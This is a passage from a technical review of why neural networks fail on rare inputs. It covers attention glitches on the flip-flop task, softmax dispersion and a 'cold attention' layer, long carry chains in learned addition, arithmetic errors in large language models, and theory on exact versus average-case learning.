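On new sequences of the training type, the transformers could appear perfect. On the sparse and dense sequences, they made scattered errors, which Liu and colleagues named attention glitches. The error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, and between points in the same run. An LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, made no errors in any of 100 runs and needed only a twentieth of the training samples.

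The paper also shows that a two-layer transformer with suitable weights can solve the task, but training did not reliably find such weights. The researchers trained 10,625 transformers, varying their size, training settings and how they represented position. Adding a penalty for spread-out attention weights, which they call attention sharpening, cut errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them.

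Training on rare sequences worked much better. The same 19-million-parameter design, trained on a mixture of sequences containing 90%, 98% and 10% ignores, made far fewer errors, and 6 of 25 runs made none in tests of more than 300,000 predictions each. Finding no errors in that many predictions suggests an error rate below about 1 in 100,000 on those kinds of sequence, but does not prove that it is zero.

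Researchers have since used the task to test new attention designs. *PaTH Attention* (2025), which changes how attention represents position, proves that a two-layer network of its type can solve the task with accuracy above 1 − 1/n^100 on all inputs up to length n. Like the 2023 paper, it shows that suitable weights exist but not whether training finds them. *TRA* (2025) uses the task to test the hypothesis that transformers fail on longer inputs because standard attention makes information about content and position conflict.

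The relevant margin for flip-flop errors is inside the network, between the attention score of the latest write and the scores of the other positions. Closeness to a boundary of the task cannot distinguish the failures from the successes, because changing the bit after the latest write always changes the correct answer, which makes every sequence a boundary input. Every input is also a boundary input for the function FIRST, which copies the first symbol of a string.

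### Sharp attention on the wrong item

Lowering the temperature changes the weights but not the order of the scores. Suppose the correct item scores 5.0 and a wrong one scores 5.1. At a temperature of 1, the wrong item gets a weight of 0.52, and the output is a nearly even blend. At 0.01, the wrong item gets 0.99995, and the output is almost entirely wrong. If the correct item had been 0.1 ahead instead, the same sharpening would have given it the 0.99995.

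The flip-flop task makes such a reversal easy. All writes match "a write" equally well, so only their positions can identify the latest. In a simplified one-layer model, Liu and colleagues show that even hard attention can choose the wrong position unless the weights satisfy an exact mathematical condition. They also found a trained network with sharpened attention that focused on an early write instead of the latest. In another case, attention was correct near the start of a long sequence but concentrated heavily on wrong positions further along.

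Veličković and colleagues give another reason not to set a trained transformer's temperature to zero. A transformer learns sharp attention by enlarging its weights, which encourages overfitting and makes a wrong item more likely to get the highest score. They instead lower the temperature by an amount that depends on how spread out the attention weights are. In maximum retrieval with 4,096 items, this raised accuracy only from 22.6% to 24.9%.

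Sharp attention also fails when the answer depends on many items. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to decide whether every number in a sequence is positive, using numbers that were mostly close to zero. When a test sequence contained the number 70, that number took almost all the weight, and the network answered "yes" even if other numbers were negative, although it could classify the individual numbers correctly. This failure, which the researchers call saturation, is the reverse of dispersion. Neither entmax nor a range of other temperatures consistently prevented it. The researchers substantially improved the results by replacing softmax with their own function, whose weights grow more slowly with the score.

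### Separating the causes

Attention can therefore select the wrong item either because the blend obscures a correct ranking or because the ranking itself is wrong. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) separates these two causes, adds a third that affects networks that repeat a layer many times, and tests a remedy for each.

Mohsenvand used the card game SET to study dispersion. Three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour or shape, is either the same on all three or different on all three. The network has to decide whether any two cards on the table form a set with a given card, so its candidates are pairs. The number of pairs grows from 28 with eight cards to 66,066 with 364 cards.

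Mohsenvand set the network's weights by hand so that its scores were correct. With the best temperature for 8 cards, the network began to make mistakes at 48 cards. When Mohsenvand lowered the temperature in line with the logarithm of the number of pairs, it made none up to 364 cards. Similarly, six networks trained on 8 cards averaged 72.0% at 364 cards with soft selection and 99.8% when Mohsenvand switched the same weights to hard selection, which removes dispersion by setting the temperature to zero.

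**Limited resolution.** Hard selection did not eliminate errors in networks trained to retrieve the highest-priority item. Mohsenvand trained 20 softmax networks on sets of at most 16 items and found that their scores depended slightly on an item's class as well as its priority. The differences between classes were equivalent to a change in priority of 0.0019 to 0.0060. The two highest priorities among 16 items are typically about 0.06 apart, so the class differences rarely change which item is selected. They often do among 4,096 items, where the typical gap is 0.0002.

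With hard selection, these networks were right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. A simulation that used only the class differences predicted each network's accuracy to within half a percentage point on average. With soft selection, the networks did worse than those of Veličković and colleagues (17.6% against 22.6%), so Mohsenvand uses them to identify the cause, not to measure how well softmax can do.

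This result strongly supports the boundary explanation. The correct answer switches where the two highest priorities are equal, but the network's answer switches a few thousandths away. Larger sets do not move either switching point, but many more inputs fall between them. Comparing the original priorities directly fixes the problem because a learned score can no longer reverse their order.

Some networks apply the same layer repeatedly, feeding each round's output into the next, so an error in one round can carry into later ones. Mohsenvand tested such a network on depth-first search, which explores a graph by following each path to its end before turning back. The network had to name each node's parent, the node from which the search reached it. At depths that occurred in training, the correct parent scored about 15 above the best alternative. Deeper in the search, this lead fell to between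 −0.6 and 4.4, and the network named the wrong parent wherever the lead was negative. On graphs of 64 nodes, the networks from three training runs named 96.6%, 76.0% and 87.6% of parents correctly.

The remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no bits and rebuild everything else from the original input in each round, so that small numerical errors cannot accumulate. A version that did this, and also compared positions directly, predicted every parent correctly on graphs of 64, 96 and 128 nodes.

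### Counting instead of blending

Mohsenvand combines the three remedies in a layer called cold attention. To retrieve the maximum, the layer compares each item's priority with every other item's, counts how many items outrank each one, and selects the item with the smallest count. The best item has a count of 0 and the second-best a count of 1, so the gap between them is 1 however many items there are.

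Hard comparisons are difficult to train because their output does not change when a weight changes slightly, so training has no slope to follow. Mohsenvand uses the exact yes-or-no result when calculating an answer, but substitutes the slope of a smooth step when adjusting the weights.

Mohsenvand trained the layer on sets of 5 to 16 items. In each of ten runs, it was at least 99.95% accurate at every set size tested, up to 16,384 items, about a thousand times the training maximum. Every error occurred when the two highest priorities were equal as floating-point numbers.

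To find out which remedy mattered, Mohsenvand also trained a network that made the same comparisons but counted softly, adding a number between 0 and 1 for each rival. The results for sets of 4,096 items separate the two problems:

| Network | Soft selection | Same weights, hard selection |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scores, no direct comparison | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Direct comparison, trained with a soft count | 42% | at least 99.96% |

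The soft-count network had learned the right comparisons, but its answers did not reflect them. Its average contribution per rival differed between classes by 0.0012 to 0.0027. This difference adds up to at most 0.04 over 15 rivals, which is harmless when the network must tell a count of 0 from a count of 1, but it adds up to between 5 and 11 over 4,095 rivals. Each remedy alone left most of the errors, but together they removed nearly all of them.

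Exact selection is less useful when the inputs are unreliable. In one experiment, a language model read short stories about families and reported the relationships in them, and the cold layer combined these reports to work out how two people were related. The language model identified 88.6% of the stated relationships correctly, but it also reported a relationship for 31% of the pairs for which the story gave none. When the layer treated every report as true, it answered 34.6% of the questions correctly, barely more than the language model's 33.3% on its own. In this setup, a false report could cause errors about many other pairs, and stronger evidence could not outweigh it. When the layer instead used the model's confidence in each report and chose the best-supported chain of relationships, it answered 56.5% correctly.

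The layer also needs more computation than ordinary attention. It stores information about every pair of items and, in each round, checks each possible third item as a link between them. The work therefore grows with the cube of the number of items, so doubling the input multiplies it by eight. Ordinary attention compares only pairs, so its work grows with the square.

A system of parity equations specifies whether the sum of each of several groups of three unknown bits is even or odd, and it is solvable if some choice of bits satisfies every equation. Mohsenvand proves that without information about the order of the items, the layer cannot decide correctly for every system whether it is solvable, whatever the layer's weights and however many rounds it runs. In a test with random weights, the layer gave identical scores to solvable and unsolvable systems built to look alike. These failures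 occur because the layer's comparisons lack the information that distinguishes solvable systems from unsolvable ones, not because of dispersion or close scores.

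## Long carries: adding networks that fail on rare sums

The one-layer network that answered 0901 to 555+446 could carry a 1 into the next column, but not through a column whose digits sum to 9. Columns like this can make the first digit of a sum depend on the last:

- 44445 + 55554 = 99999
- 44445 + 55555 = 100000

Raising one final digit by 1 changes every digit of the answer.

### How rare long carries are

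A column can do three things to a carry, which Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, call kill, generate and propagate:

- If its digits sum to 8 or less, the column kills the carry. It sends 0 to the left, whatever arrives from the right.
- If they sum to 10 or more, it generates a carry and always sends 1.
- If they sum to exactly 9, it propagates the carry, sending on whatever it receives.

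Finding the carry into a column therefore requires looking right to the first column whose digits do not sum to 9. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs sum to 9, so the probability that k given columns of a random addition all sum to 9 is 10^(−k). In binary, two of the four pairs propagate a carry, so the probability is 2^(−k).

These probabilities make an incomplete method look reliable. Suppose an adder uses only the six columns to the right of each digit and guesses the carry when each of the six sums to 9. It guesses on about one digit in a million, and half of those guesses are right. Only about one 100-digit sum in 20,000 comes out wrong, so a test on 10,000 random sums would more likely than not show no errors.

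### A gap that shrinks with every digit

A network could instead calculate the carry from the value of the lower digits. Putting a decimal point in front of the lowest k digits of each number gives two fractions, and the carry is 1 if their sum, x, is at least 1. With k = 3, the lower digits 445 and 554 give 0.999 and no carry, while 445 and 555 give 1.000 and a carry. In general, the largest x without a carry is 1 − 10^(−k) and the smallest x with a carry is 1, so the gap between them is 10^(−k).

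As with any step, the slope times the gap must be at least 2τ, where τ is the margin the readout requires on each side. The gap here is 10^-k, so the slope must be at least 2τ · 10^k. For τ = 1/4, this is 500 when k = 3 and five billion when k = 10.

Rounding can eliminate the gap. In bfloat16, 0.999 rounds to 1, so a network that stores x in this format cannot detect a missing carry at the end of a three-column chain. With 32-bit numbers, the same happens at eight columns.

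### Passing on a whole carry

The method taught in schools avoids the shrinking gap by working through the columns from right to left. If a column's digits sum to s and the incoming carry is r, the outgoing carry is

ReLU(s + r − 9) − ReLU(s + r − 10).

This is the same two-unit step, with its band now between the whole numbers 9 and 10. Its slope is 1 regardless of how many digits the numbers being added have. If a readout also rounds each carry to 0 or 1 before the next column uses it, the rounding removes any error below 1/2.

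This takes time because a chain of k columns requires k steps in a row. A network that writes its answer from left to right has to complete all k steps before it writes the first digit.

### The Neural GPU

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, an early network with enough steps for long carries. It was designed to learn procedures from examples. It stores its input in a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates every cell from its immediate neighbours. The number of rounds of updates equals the length of the input, so a carry can travel from one end to the other. Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors on numbers of up to 2,000 bits.

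Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested Neural GPUs on both chosen and random sums. Their addition networks got over 99% of random sums right, at lengths far beyond those in training. But the networks typically failed when a carry had to pass through more than about 20 binary positions, which happens at a given position in about one in a million random inputs. In decimal addition, most networks became unreliable after six digits.

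Adding long carries to the training data raised the limit on carry length but did not remove it. The training numbers had 20 digits, and the networks usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30. This suggests that they had learned to handle carries up to a certain length rather than learning a step they could repeat indefinitely.

Price and colleagues also trained a decimal adder with 1,121 different random seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. For 94% of the networks, this length was between 7 and 9 digits. Almost all the others reached at least 33, 1% reached at least 52, and the best reached 112. By rough extrapolation, they estimated that finding a network that could carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs.

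### Separating carries from rarity

Long carries are both rare and close to a decision boundary, so these failures alone do not show which property matters. A multiplication test by Price and colleagues separates the two. A network that was right on over 99% of random 100-digit multiplications could calculate 2 × 2, but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. For the padded version of 2 × 1, its answer contained the digits 176666666666885 in the middle of a long row of zeros, so it was off by more than 10^50.

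Neither calculation involves a carry. The wrong digits should all have been 0, and the product would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to change any of them, so these inputs are far in value from the relevant boundaries. But they are extremely rare, since two random 100-digit strings both start with 99 zeros with probability 10^(−198). One network failed on 38 of the 100 padded pairs of single digits. Networks with different seeds failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several networks could remove these errors. But all of the networks failed consistently on long carries.

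There is also evidence that carry chains themselves make a task harder to learn. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) trained transformers on a rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. Whether carries form chains in this task depends on the number base. In base 6, the carry out of a digit depends only on that digit. In base 8, the carry out of a 2 or a 5 also depends on the carry into it, so a run of these digits can make the first digit of the result depend on the last digit of the input.

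The networks needed about 410 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6 and about 6,200 in base 8, even though numbers are longer in base 6. Gomezjurado Gonzalez had predicted this order from the carries before training. With slightly too little training data, accuracy on odd numbers in base 8 fell as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew. Networks in every base reached full accuracy with enough data, so the long runs only increased the amount of data needed.

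### A carry with three values

Quirke and colleagues found that small transformers can learn to handle long carries well, and worked out an exact method of addition from the networks' internal workings. The method gives each column a provisional carry with one of three values: 0 if the digits sum to 8 or less, 1 if they sum to 10 or more, and U, for uncertain, if they sum to 9. In the units column, a sum of 9 gives a carry of 0 because no carry can arrive from the right.

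The following table applies the method to 555+446:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 6 |
| Last digit of the column's sum | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Carry sent on, judged from this column alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three-valued carry | U | U | 1 |
| Carry sent on after resolving U | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An operation called TriAdd resolves the uncertain values. TriAdd(X, Y) is X if X is 0 or 1, and Y if X is U. The calculation then runs as follows:

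1. For the carry out of the hundreds, combine the hundreds and tens: TriAdd(U, U) = U.
2. Combine the result with the units: TriAdd(U, 1) = 1. The thousands digit is therefore 1.
3. For the carry out of the tens, TriAdd(U, 1) = 1. The hundreds digit is the last digit of 9 + 1, which is 0.
4. The carry out of the units is 1, so the tens digit is also 0. The units digit is 1, and the answer is 1001.

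Using the third row of the table instead gives a thousands digit of 0, a hundreds digit of 9 + 0 = 9, a tens digit of 0 and a units digit of 1. The result, 0901, matches the one-layer network's answer.

TriAdd always works with three distinct values, so it has no shrinking gap. It also gives the same result for any grouping of the columns, so a network can combine neighbouring columns in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes four rounds for 16 columns instead of 16 steps.

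### Forty-six trained adders

The one-layer network made 12,621 errors in a million sums. In early experiments, adding long-carry sums to the training data sped up learning but did not lower the final loss. Adding attention heads to a single layer did not lower it either. The smallest design that helped substantially had two layers with three heads each.

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks to add, subtract or do both, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They modified 60% of the training data to include more hard cases and left the rest random. For addition, they changed some digits in one of the two numbers so that each of those columns summed to 9.

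In tests of a million questions each, 29 of the 46 networks made fewer than 10 errors. Of the 16 networks trained only to add, 13 met this standard and nine made no errors. Subtraction was less reliable. Two six-digit subtraction networks that differed only in their random seed made 2 and 3,889 errors.

A network that answers a million questions without a mistake could still have an error rate of up to 3.69 per million, at 95% confidence. There are 10 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so a network with that error rate would get about 37,000 of them wrong.

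This limit also applies only to the kind of questions in the test. In a random 13-digit sum, the lowest twelve columns all add up to 9 with probability 10^(−12), so a million random sums would almost certainly contain no such case. To show that a network is correct on these inputs, researchers have to test them deliberately or prove it from the network's weights.

### Evidence from inside the networks

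A network could be highly accurate without using the three-valued method, so Quirke and colleagues also replaced some of a network's internal numbers with those from another sum. When the replacement changed the relevant carry, only the answer digit that depended on it changed. Replacements that left this carry the same had no such effect.

In another test, they gradually moved the signal that encodes this information from its value for "no carry" to its value for "carry". The answer digit stayed the same, then switched in a single step. They found this step in addition networks for 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 digits, and in networks that both add and subtract. Training had thus produced something similar to the step that a designer could build from two ReLUs.

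The identified components also account for most of the calculation. In a five-digit adder with 152 components, the researchers kept the 48 identified ones and replaced the output of each of the others with its average. The network retained 94% of its original accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead. With a harsher form of replacement, the network with the identified components retained 62%.

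The detailed interventions cover only four networks, and they do not show which component selects the column that determines a carry. With 10 to 13 digits, the internal signals for "carry" and "no carry" are also closer together. Quirke and colleagues note that one would expect this if the networks represent the lower digits by place value. If so, these networks may have a form of the shrinking gap despite their accuracy.

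Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, independently found a similar division of labour in two-layer transformers trained on three-digit sums. The first layer added the digits in each column and separated sums of 9 from the rest. Attention in the second layer determined where a carry was needed, and the last group of units added the 1. When Kruthoff disabled these units, the networks still got most digits without an incoming carry right, but most digits that needed one were exactly 1 too low. One-layer networks never reached perfect accuracy.

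Multiplication is harder because its carries can be much larger than 1. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer got 89% of multi-digit products exactly right when spaces separated the digits, but only 1% without them. With spaces, nearly all the remaining errors were off by 1.

### One column of lookahead in language models

Language models learn addition as a small part of general training, and studies have found different mechanisms for it. Quirke and colleagues cite an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model uses lookup tables alongside an estimate of the sum's size.

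Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that several models predict a carry from only the next column to the right. For 147+255, the tens digits sum to 9, so this method cannot determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4. The researchers tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, on five sets of 100 three-digit sums. Both models did well on the first digit except in the two sets where the tens digits summed to 9, where they had trouble whether or not the ones digits produced a carry.

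The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the answer's later digits from the models' activations as the models wrote the first digit. The probes could hardly read the units digit, with accuracy below 24%. Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits at a time, showed the same weakness where one group of digits met the next.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model that looks ahead one column, and guesses at random when that column sums to 9, should get 97.4% of first digits right. Gemma scored 97.1% and 98.0% in two settings, and Mistral 94.6% and 97.5%. But their calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. A sum of 9 has a probability of 1/10, which lowers the prediction to 95%. The models mostly did better than this, so they probably use some information from further right. The pattern of failures supports the proposal more strongly than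 the match between the percentages does.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found direct signs of the shrinking gap in Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, where each carry can be 0, 1 or 2. For each column, they calculated how much the columns to its right contribute, as a continuous quantity. In 123+392+136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units to 11, so the contribution to the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The correct carry is the whole part, 1.

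The model made off-by-one errors most often when this quantity was close to a whole number and least often when it was halfway between two whole numbers. Wen and colleagues could explain much of this pattern by assuming that the model estimates the quantity with random noise and then rounds down. In the best fit, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05.

With this much noise, the estimate rounds to the wrong side 2% of the time when the true value is 0.1 from a whole number, 16% at 0.05 and 42% at 0.01. It is therefore accurate to about one decimal place, and would fail much like a one-column lookahead.

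To test whether the model uses such a quantity, the researchers shifted its internal state in the direction that separates one carry value from the next. Wrong answers near a boundary flipped after a shift of 0.1 to 0.3, while typical correct answers needed about 0.5. The researchers also used probes to read the column sum and the carry estimate. Correcting answers that disagreed with both raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. Using the probe's column sum with the true carry gave 96.0%, while using the true column sum with the probe's carry gave only 90.5%. The carry was therefore the main source of error, at least in this model.

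### Writing the lowest digit first

A masked diffusion model is a language model that starts with a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order, usually starting with those where it assigns some symbol the highest probability. Kim and No trained small models of this type on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers. They tested each model on ordinary sums and on sums where the digits in each of at least 28 adjacent columns add up to 9.

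| Training method | Ordinary sums | Long chains, most confident digit first | Long chains, lowest digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random blanks | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| PUMA: partial answers filled in by confidence | 99.9% | 90.8% | 100% |
| PAPL: extra weight on easy digits | 99.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

The models in the last two rows are almost equally accurate on ordinary sums, but one of them fails on nearly all long carry chains. If a model fills in the lowest digit first, it can work out each carry from the digit it just wrote and the two digits above it, so no step depends on distant digits. This eliminated the first two models' errors without further training. It hardly helped the third, which had not learned the individual steps reliably enough.

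In the first two models, when a chain ended before the last carry, every failure occurred in the column just to the left of the chain. The model had used the carry out of that column instead of the carry into it. In 751 cases, the PUMA model filled in that column's digit before any digit of the chain. It was right in all 441 cases where the two carries were equal and wrong in all 310 where they differed.

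LLaDA-8B, a much larger model of this type, failed on 17 of 200 sums with 28-column carry chains. It got all 200 right when it filled in the lowest digit first.

### Errors in larger models

In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues tested several widely used models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 10,000 random sums with up to 100 digits. Without tools, all of them became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini's.

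The first kind is a wrong carry from a column whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. This error occurs at a boundary but does not require a long chain. About a fifth of all columns have such a total. If a model fails on each of them independently with probability p, it correctly answers a sum containing n such columns with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 15, which is typical of 75-digit numbers, 14% of answers are wrong even though the model gets 99% of these carries right. This formula fitted Gemma 3 27B closely and the other models less well.

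The second kind is misalignment, in which the model adds digits from different columns, as if one number had shifted sideways. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three and other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. In most models, the mistakes formed two groups. Answers with wrong carries usually needed only a few digit changes to correct, while misaligned answers usually needed many. The larger errors therefore came mainly from misalignment, not from sums close to a carry boundary.

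Sums with a long carry can be easier than sums that only look as if they have one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of a model from different stages of training. The versions got 96.8% to 100% of sums right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits made a long carry look likely but none occurred. This may be because a carry through every column is a regular pattern, which a model can recognise without working through each step.

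## Why average-case training and random testing leave rare failures in place

Some of the adding networks were right on almost every random sum but wrong on most sums with long carries. Training did little to correct this because it minimises the average loss, and these rare sums contribute almost nothing to that average. Random tests miss these failures because they rarely include such sums.

### Two objectives

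Let ℓ(x, θ) be the loss of a network with weights θ on the input x. Ordinary training is a form of statistical learning, which looks for the weights with the lowest expected loss when x comes from a distribution μ:

L_μ(θ) = E[ℓ(x, θ)].

Exact learning looks for the weights with the lowest worst-case loss:

L*(θ) = sup ℓ(x, θ).

The supremum, or sup, is the smallest number that the loss never exceeds on any permitted input.

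Suppose a network has zero loss except on a set B of inputs, where its loss is at most M. If B has probability p, the expected loss is p times the average loss on B, so it is at most pM. The worst-case loss can be M however small p is.

In practice, training replaces the expected loss with an average over n examples. The chance that none of them lies in B is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). With a million examples and p = 10^(−7), this chance is about 90%. If no example lies in B, the average loss is zero, and the examples contain nothing that could correct the network's answers on B. Even if a few examples from B appear, the network may memorise them without learning the rule for the rest of B.

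### How many examples exactness takes

György and colleagues argue that researchers should switch to the second objective for systems that have to reason deductively. In arithmetic or a tax calculation, the rules determine the correct answer to every well-formed input, and one wrong step can make the conclusion wrong. Developers of a general-purpose system also do not know what inputs it will receive, so they cannot say which distribution of inputs to average over. In practice, they find a benchmark the model does badly on, add similar training data and repeat. György and colleagues see this cycle as a sign that developers want the model to be correct on every input but train it for average performance.

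The mathematical case uses linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. For strings of d bits, one such classifier outputs 0 for every string, and another outputs 1 only for the string of all 0s. A random string is all 0s with probability 2^(−d), and a learner that hasn't seen that string can't tell the two classifiers apart. For d = 100, it would need more than 6 × 10^29 random examples for an even chance of seeing it. By contrast, roughly d² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to bring a linear classifier's average error below 1/d.

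The general result concerns any two candidate rules that disagree with probability q on a random input. With fewer than 1/(2q) examples, every learning method fails to identify the correct rule with probability at least 1/4 in at least one of the two cases. The proof has three steps:

1. The chance that the examples include any disagreement is at most nq, which is less than 1/2.
2. If they include none, the learner receives the same data in both cases, so its choice cannot depend on which rule is correct.
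3. That choice is therefore wrong at least half the time for one of the rules, which gives an overall failure probability of at least 1/2 × 1/2.

A second example, closer to ordinary computation, compares two m-bit numbers. One rule outputs yes when the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other outputs yes only when it is strictly larger. Both output yes about half the time. They disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2^(−m). For 32-bit numbers, no method can reliably distinguish the rules with fewer than about two billion random examples. The equal pairs lie at the decision boundary, so distinguishing the rules means locating a jump from examples on either side of it.

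A learner could avoid this difficulty if it were biased toward the correct rule from the start, but standard networks often aren't. Gradient descent treats all the input positions of a multilayer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers) alike and, with suitable random starting weights, treats the two answers alike too. Exchanging the two numbers and reversing every answer turns "at least as large" into "strictly larger", so the two rules must be equally easy for the network to learn. The lower bound then applies to "at least as large" on its own. György and colleagues state that a similar result holds for transformers, which distinguish positions but treat the input symbols alike. In this example, exchanging 0s and 1s reverses the order of any two numbers, just as exchanging the numbers themselves does.

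All these bounds assume random examples. György and colleagues also study a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. They prove that it can learn any linear rule on d bits from at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples. For two 32-bit numbers, that is 130 examples instead of two billion. But gradient descent approached the maximum-margin solution very slowly in their simulations, and they expect a multilayer perceptron to do badly with so few examples.

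The choice of loss can also work against exactness. György and colleagues cite an experiment by Van den Broeck, who set a transformer's weights to solve a logic task exactly and then trained it further on the same task. Training it to predict the next symbol could destroy the exact solution.

Writing out intermediate steps helped more. György and colleagues trained a transformer on small logic problems, each with some facts, some if-then rules and a statement to check. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on problems generated in one of the two standard ways failed on problems generated the other way. When the training data included every step of the derivation, the transformer's accuracy was 1.0 on the kind of problem it had trained on and 0.999 on the other kind, so it had still not learned the task exactly.

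### Objections and the reach of the argument

György and colleagues respond to the objection that current methods already work and that adding benchmarks may eventually remove every error that matters. They accept that this is possible, but reply that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable when systems act on their own and an error could be catastrophic. They also think naming the real goal would speed up progress.

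Another objection is that nobody can check whether a network has learned a task exactly. Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers, for example, would take 2^64 runs, or about 18 billion billion. One reply is that formal verification and deliberate searches for failures can provide part of the answer, and that the goal of exact learning can guide the design of a learning method even when nobody can confirm success.

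The other two objections are that conventional software should do the reasoning. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, uses a learned network to guide a search with fixed rules, so a network error cannot produce an illegal move. This approach requires symbolic input. A learned translator could convert ordinary language into symbols, but it would have to be exact. György and colleagues cite a 2025 system that correctly translated 76% of mathematical statements from familiar material and 46% from unfamiliar material.

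The lower bounds prove that a network can have low average error without being exact, and that more random data can be a very inefficient remedy, but not that a particular network will fail. Adding rare sequences to the training data removed nearly all the errors in the flip-flop task, and including long carries helped the small adding networks. Both results agree with the theory, because these examples change the training distribution and so increase q.

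How much the argument matters in practice depends on how use differs from training. If inputs are random strings of 100 bits, an error on the string of all 0s will never matter. Random 32-bit numbers are equal about once in four billion pairs, but a program that compares prices or dates will often compare equal values. The argument also requires every input to have a correct answer that does not depend on the data. György and colleagues exclude tasks such as speech recognition, where only examples define what is correct.

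### Sensitivity and what an average rewards

The error from ignoring part of an input depends on how often that part matters. For a yes-or-no function on strings of bits, the influence of a position is the share of strings on which changing that bit changes the correct answer. The sum of the influences of all positions is the average sensitivity, the mean number of single-bit changes that flip the answer.

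If a rule ignores one input bit, it gives the same answer for both values of that bit. Wherever flipping the bit changes the correct answer, the rule is therefore wrong for one of the two values. Its average error on random strings is at least half the bit's influence, and the best such rule achieves this minimum.

| Task | Average sensitivity | Influence of the last bit | Lowest average error without it |
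|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY of 101 bits | 101 | 100% | 50% |
| MAJORITY of 101 bits | 8.0 | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Comparing two 32-bit numbers | 2.0 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 8.6 billion |

A network that ignores the last bit in the comparison task is right on almost every input, so training has almost no error to reduce. The same is true of a network that ignores the lowest digits in a long sum when predicting its first digit, because they rarely change that digit.

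The design of transformers appears to add to this effect. Hahn and Rofin proved in 2024 that transformers whose output is sensitive to many input symbols occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights, which makes them hard to find by training. Kövér and colleagues have since proved that, with probability 1 and for all sufficiently long inputs, a randomly initialised transformer has some strings on which no single change of symbol alters its answer. PARITY and FIRST, which copies the first symbol, have no such strings.

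Functions with no insensitive strings are common, so a shortage of them does not explain this. A random yes-or-no function on n bits is insensitive at any given string with probability 2^(−n). There are 2^n strings, so the expected number of insensitive ones is 1, and for large n about 37% of all functions have none.

The proof by Kövér and colleagues covers starting weights, not trained ones. They argue that training is very unlikely to reach functions that are so rare at the start, and they predict that even FIRST, which copies the first symbol, should be effectively unlearnable. This prediction does not follow from average sensitivity, because FIRST has an average sensitivity of only 1. The prediction also requires long enough inputs, and a transformer may well compute FIRST correctly on shorter ones.

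Noise in the training inputs strengthens the preference for insensitive functions. *Trapped by simplicity* examines functions that depend on only a few bits, where noise flips some bits of the training inputs but the answers are still those for the original inputs. For example, suppose the correct answer is 1 only if three bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 25%. When the noisy input shows three 1s, the original was 111 with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so the best guess is 0, as it is for every other noisy input. Always answering 0 is wrong 12.5% of the time on this data, while the true function is wrong 14.5% of the time, so minimising the average error selects the wrong function.

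In 3,200 learning experiments, *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) found that transformers recovered the true function only when that function's sensitivity and error on the noisy data were close to those of the best predictor for that data. This is good evidence that transformers are biased toward insensitive functions, but the setting differs from clean arithmetic, where the true function is also the one with the lowest average error.

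### Parity, where no input is safe

Every string is a boundary input for PARITY, so the task has none of the easy inputs that bimodal error depends on. Any two parity rules that use different sets of bits disagree on exactly half of all strings. A rule that uses 99 of the 100 relevant bits is no more accurate than one that uses none of them, and training gets no signal that it is close to correct.

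For this reason, parity has long been a standard hard case for gradient-based learning, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes. The theory goes back to Kearns, who in 1998 described algorithms that learn only from statistical averages over the data. In the worst case, any such algorithm needs exponentially many of these averages to learn parity.

Suitable weights exist. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives a construction that splits a string into an even number of parts and calculates a number for each, close to 1 if the part's parity is even and close to −1 if it is odd. It then combines these numbers into a single value that is 0 for one answer and at least a fixed positive amount for the other. One step of the proof requires the largest of a set of scores to exceed the others by an amount that grows like the sixth power of the input length, which suggests that such weights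 may be far from typical starting weights.

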